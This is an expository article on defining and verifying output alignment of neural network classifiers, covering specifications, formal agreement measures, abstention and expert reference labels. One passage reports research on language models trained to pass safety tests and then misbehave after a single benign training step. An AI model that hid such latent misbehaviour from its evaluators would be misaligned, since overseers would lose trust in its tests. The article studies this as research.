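# Output alignment of neural network classifiers: definitions, sampled tests and proofs

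## Classifiers, expert answers and the missing specification

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A spam filter labels each e-mail "spam" or "not spam", and a program for sorting post labels each handwritten character on an envelope as one of ten digits. Many classifiers of images, sound and text are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. The outputs of a classifier are aligned when its labels match the answers that competent experts would give for the same inputs. Output alignment depends only on the labels, so two networks with different internal workings are equally aligned if they return the same labels.

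Checking this match is harder than checking ordinary software. A programmer can compare an ordinary program with a written statement of what it should do, but no such statement exists for most of the tasks people give to neural networks.

### How a network computes a label

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input, which for an image are usually the brightness values of the pixels. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each containing many units, or neurons. A unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by fixed constants called weights, adds the results and one more constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z) for a sum z, so negative sums become zero and positive sums stay unchanged. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts from a network that computes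 max(0, 2x + 1). For x = 3 it returns 7, and for x = −2 it returns 0. A unit is "off" when it returns zero and "on" otherwise.

The last layer has one unit for each label, and its output is the label's score. The classifier returns the label with the largest score. Many networks first apply the softmax function, which replaces each score s with exp(s) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so users can read them as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it never changes the label.

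A small example shows how much a classifier's correctness depends on its weights. A network is meant to report which of two unequal integers, a and b, is larger. One unit computes max(0, a − b) as the score for "first", and another computes max(0, b − a) as the score for "second". The network is correct on every pair. On (3, 5), for example, the scores are 0 and 2, and it returns "second". If one weight is changed so that the first unit computes max(0, a − 0.9b), the network is still right on (3, 5), (10, 40) and (50, 7). But on (50, 51) the scores are 4.1 and 1, and it returns "first". Over the 4,032 ordered pairs of unequal integers from 0 to 63, the altered network returns a wrong label or a tie on 72.

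Anyone can find the fault in this example by algebra, but real networks are much larger. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) calls a network for classifying handwritten digits small, though it has over 60,000 weights and other parameters. A network's general design doesn't determine what it computes, either. By the universal approximation theorem, networks of ReLU units can come as close as one likes to any continuous function, including functions that give wrong answers.

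### Training, testing and the input distribution

Engineers set the weights by training the network. They collect training data, a set of inputs that each carry a correct label, and choose a loss function, which measures how bad the network's output is on one example. A training program starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss. In practice, it estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step, because using the whole data set would be too slow.

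A network can do well on its training data and badly on other inputs, so engineers set aside some labelled examples as test data. Accuracy on the test data is the fraction of these examples on which the network's label equals the expert's label. "Accuracy" can also mean the probability that the network labels the next input it receives in use correctly. Test accuracy estimates this probability but need not equal it.

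The input distribution, D, is the probability distribution from which the inputs a classifier meets in use are drawn. Its support, S, is the set of inputs that can occur. For a classifier of photographs, S excludes nearly all the inputs the network could accept, since, as Albarghouthi points out, most combinations of pixel values are meaningless noise. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs that the network should never encounter. They add that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the set of inputs it will encounter. Engineers usually approximate this set by the union of small regions around the training examples.

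### Why there is no specification to check against

Proofs about programs are almost as old as programs. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the factorial of its input. He proved a small lemma for each instruction and combined the lemmas into a proof about the whole routine. Computer scientists call this property functional correctness, which means that the program computes exactly the function that a mathematical definition describes.

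Turing needed both the program and the definition. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2021) describes the general task as proving that a program M satisfies a stated property P. For example, M might be a program whose parallel parts take turns using locks, and P might be that these parts never block one another permanently. For programs that interact with their surroundings, the proof often includes a description of the environment. Work on proofs for AI has kept this form. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) defines the goal as strong, ideally provable, assurance that an AI system meets requirements stated in mathematics.

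For a classifier that recognises cats, every weight of M is available, but P is missing. Albarghouthi considers functional correctness an unrealistic aim for deep learning, because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat in an image or to translate English correctly into Hindi. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that engineers have traditionally turned to machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm for getting from one to the other. Someone who could write down which conditions on pixel values make an image a cat could usually program those conditions directly, without machine learning.

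Huang and colleagues write that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, and that a classifier should ideally assign the labels a human would. They represent human perception as a function from images to labels and treat the network as an approximation to it, built from a finite number of training examples. Such a function is a reference function, h, which gives the expert answer for each input. We can use h to state theorems about agreement with experts, but its values are usually available only for inputs that experts have labelled.

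One way around the difficulty is to specify the larger system that contains the network. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues judge a formal specification of a task that mimics human perception to be "very hard, if not impossible" to write, but note that the larger system often has one. For a car with automatic emergency braking, the requirement is that the distance to any obstacle stays above a fixed minimum whenever the car is moving. This is a precise formula, but it does not refer to images and does not turn into a specification for the car's image classifier. Engineers can use it to derive regions of input in which to search for dangerous errors, but these regions do not determine the correct label for each image.

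A second way is to specify only part of the behaviour, with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. The oldest standard benchmark in neural network verification is a network that advises an aircraft on how to avoid collisions, and the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote nine properties for it. Under one of them, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can state the dangerous cases directly. For images, the most studied property is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input leave the label unchanged.

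Partial properties can rule out serious faults, but they fall well short of output alignment, since a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust. Defining robustness also takes human judgement, because someone must decide which changes are small enough to leave the right answer unchanged. Albarghouthi shows how easily a formula can get this wrong. If a precondition lets every pixel of a handwritten 7 change by the full range of brightness, it also admits all-black and all-white images, which are not 7s. Like some other researchers, he holds that writing the specification is harder than verifying that a network meets it.

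### Two running examples

Two tasks will serve as examples from here on. In one of them the specification exists, and in the other it does not.

The four-integer task comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The input is a sequence of four integers, each from 0 to 63, and the network should name the largest. The reference function is a formula, h(x) = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄). The input distribution is uniform over all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so they all belong to the support. The network has 64 scores, one for each possible answer. It is a very small transformer, a type of network best known from language models. Instead of layers of ReLU units, it has a single layer of attention, which combines information from the four positions and gives some positions more weight than others.

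Gross and colleagues trained this network 151 times with different random seeds, each time on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. The task has no practical use, since one line of ordinary code could do it. They chose sequences of four because that was the greatest length at which they could run a network on every possible input and so compare any other method with the exact result. The inputs are equally likely, but some answers are correct more often than others. 63 is correct for 1,024,255 inputs, about 6% of the total, while 0 is correct for exactly one.

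The digit task uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the input is a list of 784 brightness values, commonly stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The network outputs ten scores, one for each digit. The right answer is the digit that a competent reader would see. If a drip of ink falls beside a 7, a reader will still see a 7, but if a stroke closes the top of a 4, some readers may see a 9. Nobody has a formula that separates harmless marks from those that change the digit.

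The digit task also lacks a definition of its support. The support should contain the images that people's handwriting and the scanning equipment can produce, but no one can say exactly where these images end and meaningless patterns begin. When the four-integer network and its reference function disagree, a quick calculation shows which is right for any input, but with digits someone has to ask a person.

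### Right on the tests, right on average, right on every input

A person who reports that a classifier "gets the answers right" may be making any of three claims, and people often confuse them.

The weakest claim is that the classifier's label matched the expert's on every input in a finite test list. This claim requires no knowledge of the input distribution and implies nothing about inputs outside the list. For example, the altered network for two integers would pass a test on (3, 5), (10, 40) and (50, 7).

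A classifier is right on average if an input drawn from D has only a small probability of receiving the wrong label. Huang and colleagues describe this as the traditional way to express the correctness of a neural network classifier, and call it risk. The claim covers untested inputs, but only in aggregate. If all unequal pairs are equally likely, the altered network has an accuracy of 98.2%, yet it is wrong on (50, 51) every time someone enters that pair. Ordinary training aims at average correctness because it lowers an average loss and does not separately require every input to be labelled correctly.

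The strongest claim is that the classifier is right on every input in the support, meaning that f(x) = h(x) for every x in S, where f is the function the network computes. A single counterexample in S refutes it, however rarely that input occurs. Errors outside S do not count, so the claim depends on where the boundary of S lies. For the four-integer task, the claim is exact and a computer can check it. For the digit task, h and S are undefined, so it is hard even to state what a proof would have to establish.

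A classifier that is right on every input is also right on average and on any test drawn from the support. But a classifier can have high average accuracy, or pass such a test, and still be wrong on many inputs. For example, the 151 networks of Gross and colleagues have a mean accuracy of 0.9992 over all possible inputs, yet they give an average of about 13,400 wrong answers per network.

Errors may also be concentrated in one part of the input space. For example, a four-integer network might fail exactly when all four numbers are below 7. There are 7⁴ = 2,401 such inputs, so its accuracy under the uniform distribution is 99.986%, and a test on 1,000 random inputs would miss all of them about 87% of the time. A nursery that used the network to find the oldest of four children, all under seven, would get a wrong answer every time. The accuracy measured under the uniform distribution doesn't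 apply there because the nursery's inputs follow a different distribution.

For this reason, Huang and colleagues study the safety of individual decisions rather than the average. They take one image and a region around it in which they assume a human would give every image the same label, then try to prove that the network's label doesn't change within that region. This is the every-input claim restricted to a small part of the support, with the network's own label for the central image replacing h. If that label is wrong, a successful proof shows that the network repeats the error throughout the region.

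## Ways to define agreement between a classifier and experts

The strictest definition is exact agreement, the formal name for being right on every input:

f(x) = h(x) for every x in S,

where S is the support of the input distribution D. The definition ignores all other inputs, so a digit classifier could satisfy it and still label a photograph of a tree "8".

A weaker and more common definition, ε-agreement, limits how often errors occur:

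Pr(f(x) ≠ h(x)) ≤ ε,

where x is a random input from D and ε is a number from 0 to 1. A classifier passes if its errors have a total probability of at most ε, whichever inputs they fall on and however serious they are.

Exact agreement implies ε-agreement for every ε ≥ 0. A random input from D lies in S with probability 1, and f and h give the same label throughout S, so they disagree with probability 0.

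If S is finite, ε-agreement implies exact agreement only when ε is less than p, the probability of the rarest input in S. A classifier that is wrong on even one input in S has an error probability of at least p, so it can't satisfy ε-agreement when ε is less than p. When ε is p or more, a classifier that is wrong only on the rarest input satisfies ε-agreement without agreeing exactly.

In the four-integer task, p is 1/16,777,216, or about 0.00000006, so an accuracy figure proves exact agreement only if it is above 99.999994%. The networks that Gross and colleagues trained have a mean accuracy of 99.92%, which leaves about 13,400 wrong inputs per network on average.

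The condition is useless in practice for digits. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible lists of brightness values, a number with 1,889 digits. Even if only a tiny fraction of them belong to S, the rarest will have a probability far below any measurable error rate. If brightness could take any real value, a single image would normally have probability zero, so an error probability of exactly 0 would still allow isolated errors.

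### Errors weighted by cost or counted by group

Some mistakes matter more than others. Let c(a, b) be the cost of returning label a when the expert answer is b, with no cost when a = b. A limit κ on the expected cost of disagreement is the condition

E[c(f(x), h(x))] ≤ κ,

where E stands for the average over inputs from D. If every error costs 1, this is ε-agreement with ε = κ. In general, let c_min be the cost of the cheapest possible error and c_max the cost of the dearest. Every error costs at least c_min and at most c_max, so

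c_min × Pr(error) ≤ expected cost ≤ c_max × Pr(error).

It follows that a classifier with ε-agreement has an expected cost of at most c_max × ε, and that a classifier with an expected cost of at most κ has an error probability of at most κ / c_min.

In the four-integer task, for example, the cost could be the difference between the two answers. Two networks that are each wrong on 0.08% of inputs have the same accuracy, but the expected cost is 0.0008 for one whose wrong answers are off by one and 0.0504 for one that returns 0 instead of 63.

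In an average, many small gains can still outweigh a rare disaster. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes two driving models that learn by imitating people. Model A predicts human steering on wide, empty roads slightly better than model B, but it handles rare hazards worse. Because wide roads are so common, A has the lower average loss, though it is more dangerous. Giving hazards more weight could reverse the ranking, but someone would first have to decide how much weight to give them.

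Worst-group agreement avoids this trade. Engineers name groups of inputs G₁, …, G_k, each with a positive probability, and require

Pr(f(x) ≠ h(x) given that x is in Gᵢ) ≤ ε for every i.

If the groups partition S, worst-group agreement implies ε-agreement, because the overall error rate is a weighted average of the groups' error rates. Conversely, ε-agreement guarantees only that the error rate in Gᵢ is at most ε / Pr(Gᵢ), because errors inside Gᵢ can't be more probable than all errors together. If Pr(Gᵢ) ≤ ε, this bound is at least 1, so it doesn't restrict the error rate in Gᵢ.

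The four-integer inputs fall into 64 groups according to their correct answer. Ten of these groups contain the inputs whose largest number is 9 or less, which total 10⁴ = 10,000. A network with 99.92% accuracy makes about 13,400 errors, so it could be wrong on every input in those ten groups. Engineers could instead make every input its own group. The error rate in each group would then be either 0 or 1, so any limit below 1 would require exact agreement.

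Worst-group agreement protects only the groups that someone has defined. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a cow detector whose training and test photographs all show cows in grassy fields. The detector may rely on the grass and miss cows on sand. Measuring agreement on a group of cows on sand would expose the fault, but grouping cows by breed might not.

### Several acceptable answers

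When experts accept more than one answer, the reference can be a set. Let A(x) be the set of labels that experts accept for x. Set-valued agreement requires

f(x) ∈ A(x) for every x in S,

or, with a tolerance, Pr(f(x) ∉ A(x)) ≤ ε. For a handwritten 4 whose top is nearly closed, A(x) might be {4, 9}. If A(x) contains only h(x), these are the definitions of exact agreement and ε-agreement again. If A(x) contains h(x) and other labels as well, agreement with h implies set-valued agreement, but a classifier can satisfy the set-valued version and differ from h wherever A(x) offers a choice. The definition becomes weaker as the sets grow, and if every A(x) includes all the labels, every classifier passes.

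*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) uses sets in this way for robots, where several actions may be equally good. It represents a person's values by a reward function R and the robot's by R′, and writes OPT(R) for the set of all policies, or ways of acting, that are optimal under R. The robot is exactly aligned if OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R), so that any policy the robot might choose is also optimal for the person. A robot can meet this definition even if it would never choose some of the policies that are optimal for the person.

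Their approximate version requires the robot to come within ε of the best achievable value in every state. The corresponding condition for a classifier is c(f(x), h(x)) ≤ ε for every x in S. This implies an expected cost of at most ε, but not a low error rate. With ε = 1 in the four-integer task, a network that is always off by one would meet the condition with an accuracy of 0%.

Overman, Vallon and Bayati (2024), in *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control*, define alignment without starting from expert answers. An aligned model is one that belongs to a set 𝒫 of functions with some desired behaviour. For a model that returns one answer at a time, its distance from 𝒫 is

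the smallest value of Pr(f(x) ≠ g(x)) over all functions g in 𝒫

The distance from a classifier f to a set of functions 𝒫 is the smallest probability, over inputs x, that f(x) differs from g(x) for some g in 𝒫 (strictly the infimum, since there may be no smallest value). If h is the only member of 𝒫, a distance of at most ε is ε-agreement. If 𝒫 contains every function whose output is always in the set A(x) of acceptable answers, it is set-valued agreement. In that case the closest g equals f wherever f(x) is acceptable, so the distance is the probability that f(x) is not in A(x).

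A set of functions can also express conditions that relate the outputs for different inputs. Overman and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts how long cancer patients will survive, where predicted survival should not rise as the stage of the cancer advances. A list of acceptable answers for each patient cannot capture this condition, because whether one prediction is acceptable depends on the others. Engineers can check the condition without knowing the right answer for any patient. But because it does not depend on the right answers, it also allows large errors, and a model that predicts the same survival time for every patient satisfies it.

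### Declining to answer

A classifier may also abstain, passing the input to a person. Write ⊥ for this response, and divide S into the inputs that the classifier must answer and those it must decline. Exact agreement with abstention requires

f(x) = h(x) for every x that it must answer, and
f(x) = ⊥ for every x that it must decline.

Formally, this is exact agreement with refusal as one more label, so all the relations above still hold. In practice, an unnecessary refusal usually does less harm than a wrong label, so a natural way to relax the definition is to use expected loss.

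Both conditions are necessary. If only wrong answers counted, a classifier that declined every input would be perfect. *Conformal Alignment* (2024) gives a method for selecting trustworthy outputs of a large model. For any model and any data distribution, it guarantees that on average a chosen fraction of the selected outputs meet the user's criterion. The guarantee covers only the selected outputs, so it doesn't limit how many good outputs the method rejects.

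Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *VisAlign*, built a set of test images around the split between answering and declining. The labels are ten mammals, among them tiger, zebra and human. The 900 images fall into three groups:

- Must-Act: 300 images in which one of the ten mammals is easy to recognise. Some are ordinary photographs, some show the animal in an unlikely place, and some contain slight noise calculated to mislead a classifier.
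- Must-Abstain: 400 images that a classifier should decline. They show unrelated objects, close relatives of the ten mammals such as donkeys, creatures that combine two animals, and drawings or sculptures.
- Uncertain: 200 images with cropping, blur or other damage, from slight to severe.

The specification includes which inputs the classifier should answer and which it should decline. A drawing of an elephant is in the Must-Abstain group because Lee and colleagues limited the task to realistic photographs, but a different specification could reasonably require the answer "elephant".

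For each uncertain image, 134 people recruited online chose one of the mammals or abstained. Their answers form a distribution p over eleven options, and Lee and colleagues compare it with the probabilities q that the classifier gives to the same options. They use the Hellinger distance, whose standard form is

H(p, q) = √( ½ Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ).

The distance is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when they have no option in common. It is stricter than label agreement, since two classifiers with the same labels can have different probabilities. When people are unanimous, however, it depends only on the probability that the classifier gives to their answer. If q is now that probability, the distance is √(1 − √q). A classifier that gives 0.7 to "tiger" has a distance of 0.40 whether it puts the other 0.3 on abstaining or spreads it over three other animals. Lee and colleagues wanted a measure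 that separates these two cases, but the standard Hellinger distance can do so only when people's answers are divided.

They tested five designs of image network, each with several rules for deciding when to abstain. The networks had trained only on ordinary photographs of the ten mammals. DenseNet, with a rule based on its softmax probabilities, had an average distance of 0.079 on ordinary photographs and 0.997 on all four kinds of Must-Abstain image, so it gave almost no probability to abstaining on those images. A different rule, which compares an image with the nearest training images, reduced the Must-Abstain distances to between 0.61 and 0.66. The distance on ordinary photographs rose to 0.272, because the network gave more probability to abstaining on images it should have classified.

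Lee and colleagues also score the final decisions. A classifier earns 1 point for correctly labelling a Must-Act image or abstaining on a Must-Abstain image. It earns 0 for abstaining on a Must-Act image and loses c points for a wrong label. Uncertain images count as Must-Act if more than half of the people recognised the animal. The other uncertain images count as Must-Abstain, but naming the true animal in them loses no points. How good a classifier looks depends heavily on c. With c = 0, the best system scored 526 out of a possible 900. With c = 450, the same system scored −115,124 because of 257 penalised errors, and every other system also scored far below zero.

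### Forbidden outputs and families of requirements

Some definitions list only what a system must not do. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, start with a set O of forbidden pairs, each made up of an input x and an output y. A model is statically aligned if

f(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O.

The definition is meant for language models, where a forbidden pair might be a request for help making a bomb and a reply with usable instructions. "Statically" means that the definition applies to the model before any further training.

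If the list O contains every pair (x, y) with x in S and y ≠ h(x), only correct outputs are allowed, and this definition becomes exact agreement. For the four-integer task, the list would need 63 wrong answers for each of the 16,777,216 inputs, more than a billion pairs. If O instead contains the pairs with y outside A(x), the definition becomes set-valued agreement. Real lists cover far fewer inputs and place no restriction on the rest. Bakman and colleagues deliberately keep alignment separate from usefulness, so a model that refuses every request is aligned as long as no refusal is on the list. Impossibility proofs about alignment often need only a yes-or-no verdict on outputs, such as the one given by the judge function in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024).

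Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use many requirements in place of a single average. They call their framework Aligned-PAC, after probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory of how many examples a learner needs to reach a low error with high probability. Each requirement, or proxy, consists of a loss function ℓ, a distribution D′ of inputs and a threshold τ. A classifier meets the requirement if its average loss on inputs from D′ is at most τ. The requirements themselves come from a distribution T, and the aim is to minimise

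Pr(E[ℓ(f, x)] > τ), with (ℓ, D′, τ) from T and x from D′.

This is the probability that the classifier fails a randomly chosen requirement.

Several of the earlier definitions are special cases. Suppose the loss is 1 when f(x) differs from h(x) and 0 otherwise. If there is a single requirement, with distribution D and threshold ε, the probability of failure is 0 exactly when ε-agreement holds. If there is one requirement for each of a finite number of groups, the probability is 0 exactly when worst-group agreement holds, and each group can have its own error limit. A classifier gains nothing by doing better than a threshold requires, so extra accuracy on grass can't make up for failure on sand. T can also give a large weight to a hazard that is rare in ordinary use.

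Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much a test shows about requirements it doesn't include. The test draws random requirements from T and fresh examples for each, and the classifier passes only if its average loss is within the threshold on every requirement drawn. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and the classifier's expected loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 5% of requirements. With 35 examples per requirement, the test detects each of these violations at least half the time. The classifier therefore fails a random requirement with probability above 0.025, and passes 120 in a row with probability below 0.975¹²⁰, or about 4.8%. So 4,200 labelled examples are enough to keep the risk of accepting such a classifier under 5%. For a fraction α of requirements, a margin γ and a risk δ, 2 ln(1/δ) / α requirements and ln 2 / (2γ²) examples for each are enough, with both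 numbers rounded up.

The guarantee depends on the quality of T, which someone has to construct. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that a large collection of near-duplicate requirements may omit an important part of the task. They also leave open how many requirements a network must train on before its success extends to new ones.

### Whether matching outputs is enough

All of these definitions describe a network only by its outputs, so two networks that always give the same outputs get the same result under each definition. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) calls such approaches behavioural because they use inputs and outputs but not the values the network computes in between.

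The way a network computes its outputs can still be evidence about inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose the task is to name the larger of two unequal integers from 0 to 63. One program subtracts the second number from the first and checks the sign. Another looks up the answer in a table of all 4,032 pairs, and returns "first" for any other pair. Both agree exactly with the reference function, but on (64, 70) the first program is right and the second is wrong. Someone could predict this by reading the programs, but not by testing them on all 4,032 pairs.

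For a trained network, the same problem arises inside the support, because tests cover only part of it. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that tests don't directly measure behaviour on inputs outside the tested range. On this view, output alignment is still the goal, and examining a network's internals is one way to find out whether the network achieves it.

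Internals also matter if engineers intend to train the network further. Bakman and colleagues prove that even unlimited testing of a model's outputs can't show whether the model will stay aligned after one more step of training, because different weights can compute the same function but respond differently to the same training step. For example, a tiny network might compute w₂ × w₁ × x and return the label "positive" when the result is above zero. With weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 it computes x, and with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 it also computes x. Each version then trains for one step on the example x = 1 with target 0.5, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The first version's output for x = 1 falls from 1 to about 0.90. In the second version, w₂ falls from 0.1 to −0.4, so the output falls to about −4.0 and the label becomes "negative", although the target was positive.

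Bakman and colleagues found the same effect in language models, some of which passed standard safety tests and then misbehaved after one training step on harmless data. They had trained these models to behave this way, so the experiment shows that the failure is possible but not how often it arises by accident. The result doesn't affect the output alignment of a classifier with fixed weights. But if an engineer updates the weights, the classifier computes a new function f, and the old evidence may not apply to it.

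Some researchers want a classifier to be right for the right reasons, not only to match experts' outputs. Their main argument is that experts' reasons usually continue to work in unfamiliar situations, while accidental cues don't. A detector that recognises cows by their shape should still recognise a cow on a beach, but a detector that relies on grass won't, even if both have been correct on every photograph so far. If S is uncertain, as it is for almost any task with images, a correct label given for a bad reason suggests that the classifier may get later inputs wrong.

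There is good evidence that image networks can treat images very differently from how people do. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, recorded the values that an ordinary image produced at one layer of a network. They then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced almost the same values there. Later layers receive nearly the same numbers for both images, so the network treats the two as the same. People then judged whether the adjusted image looked more like the original or the noise it started from. For three standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, people chose the original in 0%, 5% and 0% of trials. For networks of the same three designs that had adversarial training, which includes images altered to cause errors, people chose the original in 93% to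 99.5% of trials.

Whether these images count against a network's output alignment depends on the definition. Exact agreement does not cover patterns that look like noise if they lie outside S, but under a definition that requires the classifier to decline such patterns, any label it gives them is an error.

The percentages also depend on how the researchers search for images. When Nanda and colleagues searched deliberately for images that look unlike the original, they found them for every network, including the adversarially trained ones. Resistance to altered images also doesn't guarantee that a network categorizes things as people do, as Reznik, Lapid and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

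The VisAlign results are consistent with networks relying on backgrounds. For DenseNet with a basic abstention rule, the average distance from the human answer was 0.094 on ordinary photographs and 0.258 on images of the same species in unlikely places, though people find both easy. However, Lee and colleagues made the second set with an image generator, so some of the difference may come from the images being artificial rather than from their backgrounds.

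Training for human-like reasons need not reduce accuracy. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, trained vision networks both to give correct labels and to imitate human explanations, and their accuracy rose. He also found that heat maps of the image regions behind a decision, a common way to examine a network's reasons, gave users little help in complex cases. The maps show where the important pixels are but not what the network detects there.

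*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) defines aligned explanations without reference to experts. An explanation is aligned if the network computes importance weights π(x) for interpretable features z and obtains its output from the weights and features by a simple function, ŷ = g(π(x), z). The explanation is then part of the computation instead of being constructed afterwards. High accuracy alone can't produce this property, so engineers have to build it into the network. A cow detector could satisfy the definition even if its explanation gave "green background" as the main reason. Rejecting that detector would also require comparing its reasons with the experts' reasons.

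Comparing a network's reasons with those of experts is difficult because experts often can't say how they recognise a digit or a face. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) notes that directly comparing the internals of networks and people may require brain scans, and proposes studying behaviour and errors instead. A network may also use a reliable cue that experts have never noticed, and a definition that strictly requires human reasons would reject its correct answers. If a classifier with fixed weights is known to be right on every input in S, requiring human reasons can't improve its labels there. Human reasons are most useful when S is uncertain or the tests are incomplete.

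## How expert answers become a reference

Every definition of agreement takes the expert answers as given. If h is a formula, as in the four-integer task, the answers can be computed. Otherwise, engineers ask people to label a sample of inputs and apply a rule that turns the labels into a reference. People disagree and make mistakes, and two rules can produce different references from the same labels.

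### Four rules for combining answers

The rule that takes the least expert time is to ask one expert and record the answer. Under majority vote, several experts answer independently and the most common answer becomes the label. Under adjudication, experts also answer independently, but then discuss any inputs they labeled differently until they agree. The fourth rule keeps every answer, so the reference for each input is a distribution over labels.

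*Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* describes how three expert pathologists adjudicated slides of breast tissue. They first assessed each slide without seeing one another's conclusions. They then received their initial assessments back and, with a facilitator, re-examined the disputed areas together at a microscope with several eyepieces, continuing the discussion until all three agreed.

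An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Five readers, A to E, label three images of digits. When they discuss image 3, reader E points out a faint stroke along the bottom, and the others change their answer to 2.

| Image | Answers of A, B, C, D, E | Reader A alone | Majority vote | Adjudication | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7: 100% |
| 2 | 9, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4: 60%, 9: 40% |
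| 3 | 1, 7, 7, 7, 2 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 7: 60%, 1: 20%, 2: 20% |

A classifier that returns 7, 4 and 7 has an accuracy of 33% against reader A, 100% against the majority and 67% against the panel. It agrees with a randomly chosen reader 73% of the time.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, argue for keeping the whole distribution of answers. Their data set, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 answers for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with ten labels such as "cat", "dog" and "truck". They recruited 2,571 members of the public online to label the images, and each image received about 51 answers.

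When the reference is a distribution, engineers can compare probabilities as well as labels. Peterson and colleagues use cross-entropy, which for one image is −Σ p(c) log q(c), where p(c) is the share of people who chose label c and q(c) is the network's probability for it. On image 2, a network that gives 60% to "4" and 40% to "9" has a cross-entropy of 0.67, while one that gives 99% to "4" and 1% to "9" has a cross-entropy of 1.85, though both return the same label. Networks trained on the full distributions were also slightly more accurate on new images, averaging 84.5% on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images outside the test set, against 83.5% for networks trained on single labels.

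### How much experts disagree

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 practising pathologists in the United States with those of a panel of three experts. Each pathologist diagnosed 60 of 240 biopsies, from one slide per biopsy, choosing in effect among four categories: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it), ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) and invasive cancer.

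The pathologists agreed with the panel on 75.3% of the 6,900 diagnoses. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia. The panel's experts were unanimous on only 180 of the 240 cases before discussion. Overall agreement would probably be higher in ordinary practice, because Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many cases of atypia and carcinoma in situ, and because pathologists normally see several slides and can order further tests.

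Majority vote and adjudication sometimes gave different answers. In 17 cases, the experts initially disagreed, then reached a consensus that differed from the participants' most common diagnosis. Using the most common diagnosis instead in those cases barely changed the overall results, but it would change h on each of them.

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared two references from the same three retina specialists. They graded 1,813 photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, on a scale from "none" to "proliferative". The first reference was the majority vote of their independent grades, and the second was the final grade after they adjudicated their disagreements. The final grade differed from the majority vote on 113 images (6.2%) and was more severe on 97 of them. Of the 210 images with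 a final grade of moderate disease or worse, 25 had a majority vote below moderate.

The discussions corrected oversights and also changed the definitions. Krause and colleagues report that the standard boundaries between grades left some cases unclear, and that many disagreements disappeared once the specialists agreed on more precise boundaries. For a related condition, some specialists had counted deposits over a wider area of the retina than others. In such cases the specialists may have seen the same thing but applied different rules.

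The choice of reference also affected how good a network appeared. Krause and colleagues measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, an older network had an area of 0.952 against the majority vote and 0.942 against the adjudicated grades. Their improved network had an area of 0.986 against both, so the measured improvement was 0.034 against the majority vote and 0.044 against the adjudicated grades.

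Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is very common. A grader who wrote "none" for every photograph would have agreed with the retina panel 81.5% of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm* reports a kappa of 0.61 for three pathologists who scored 199 lung cancer samples. All three agreed on 124 samples, or 62%.

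### Expert opinion and independent truth

An expert's answer can differ from the fact it is about. A radiologist judges from a mammogram whether the breast contains cancer, while a later biopsy examines the tissue itself. If a classifier finds cancers that radiologists miss, those detections count as errors when compared with the radiologists' answers, even though the biopsies confirm them. Engineers therefore have to decide whether h should be the radiologists' answer or the biopsy result.

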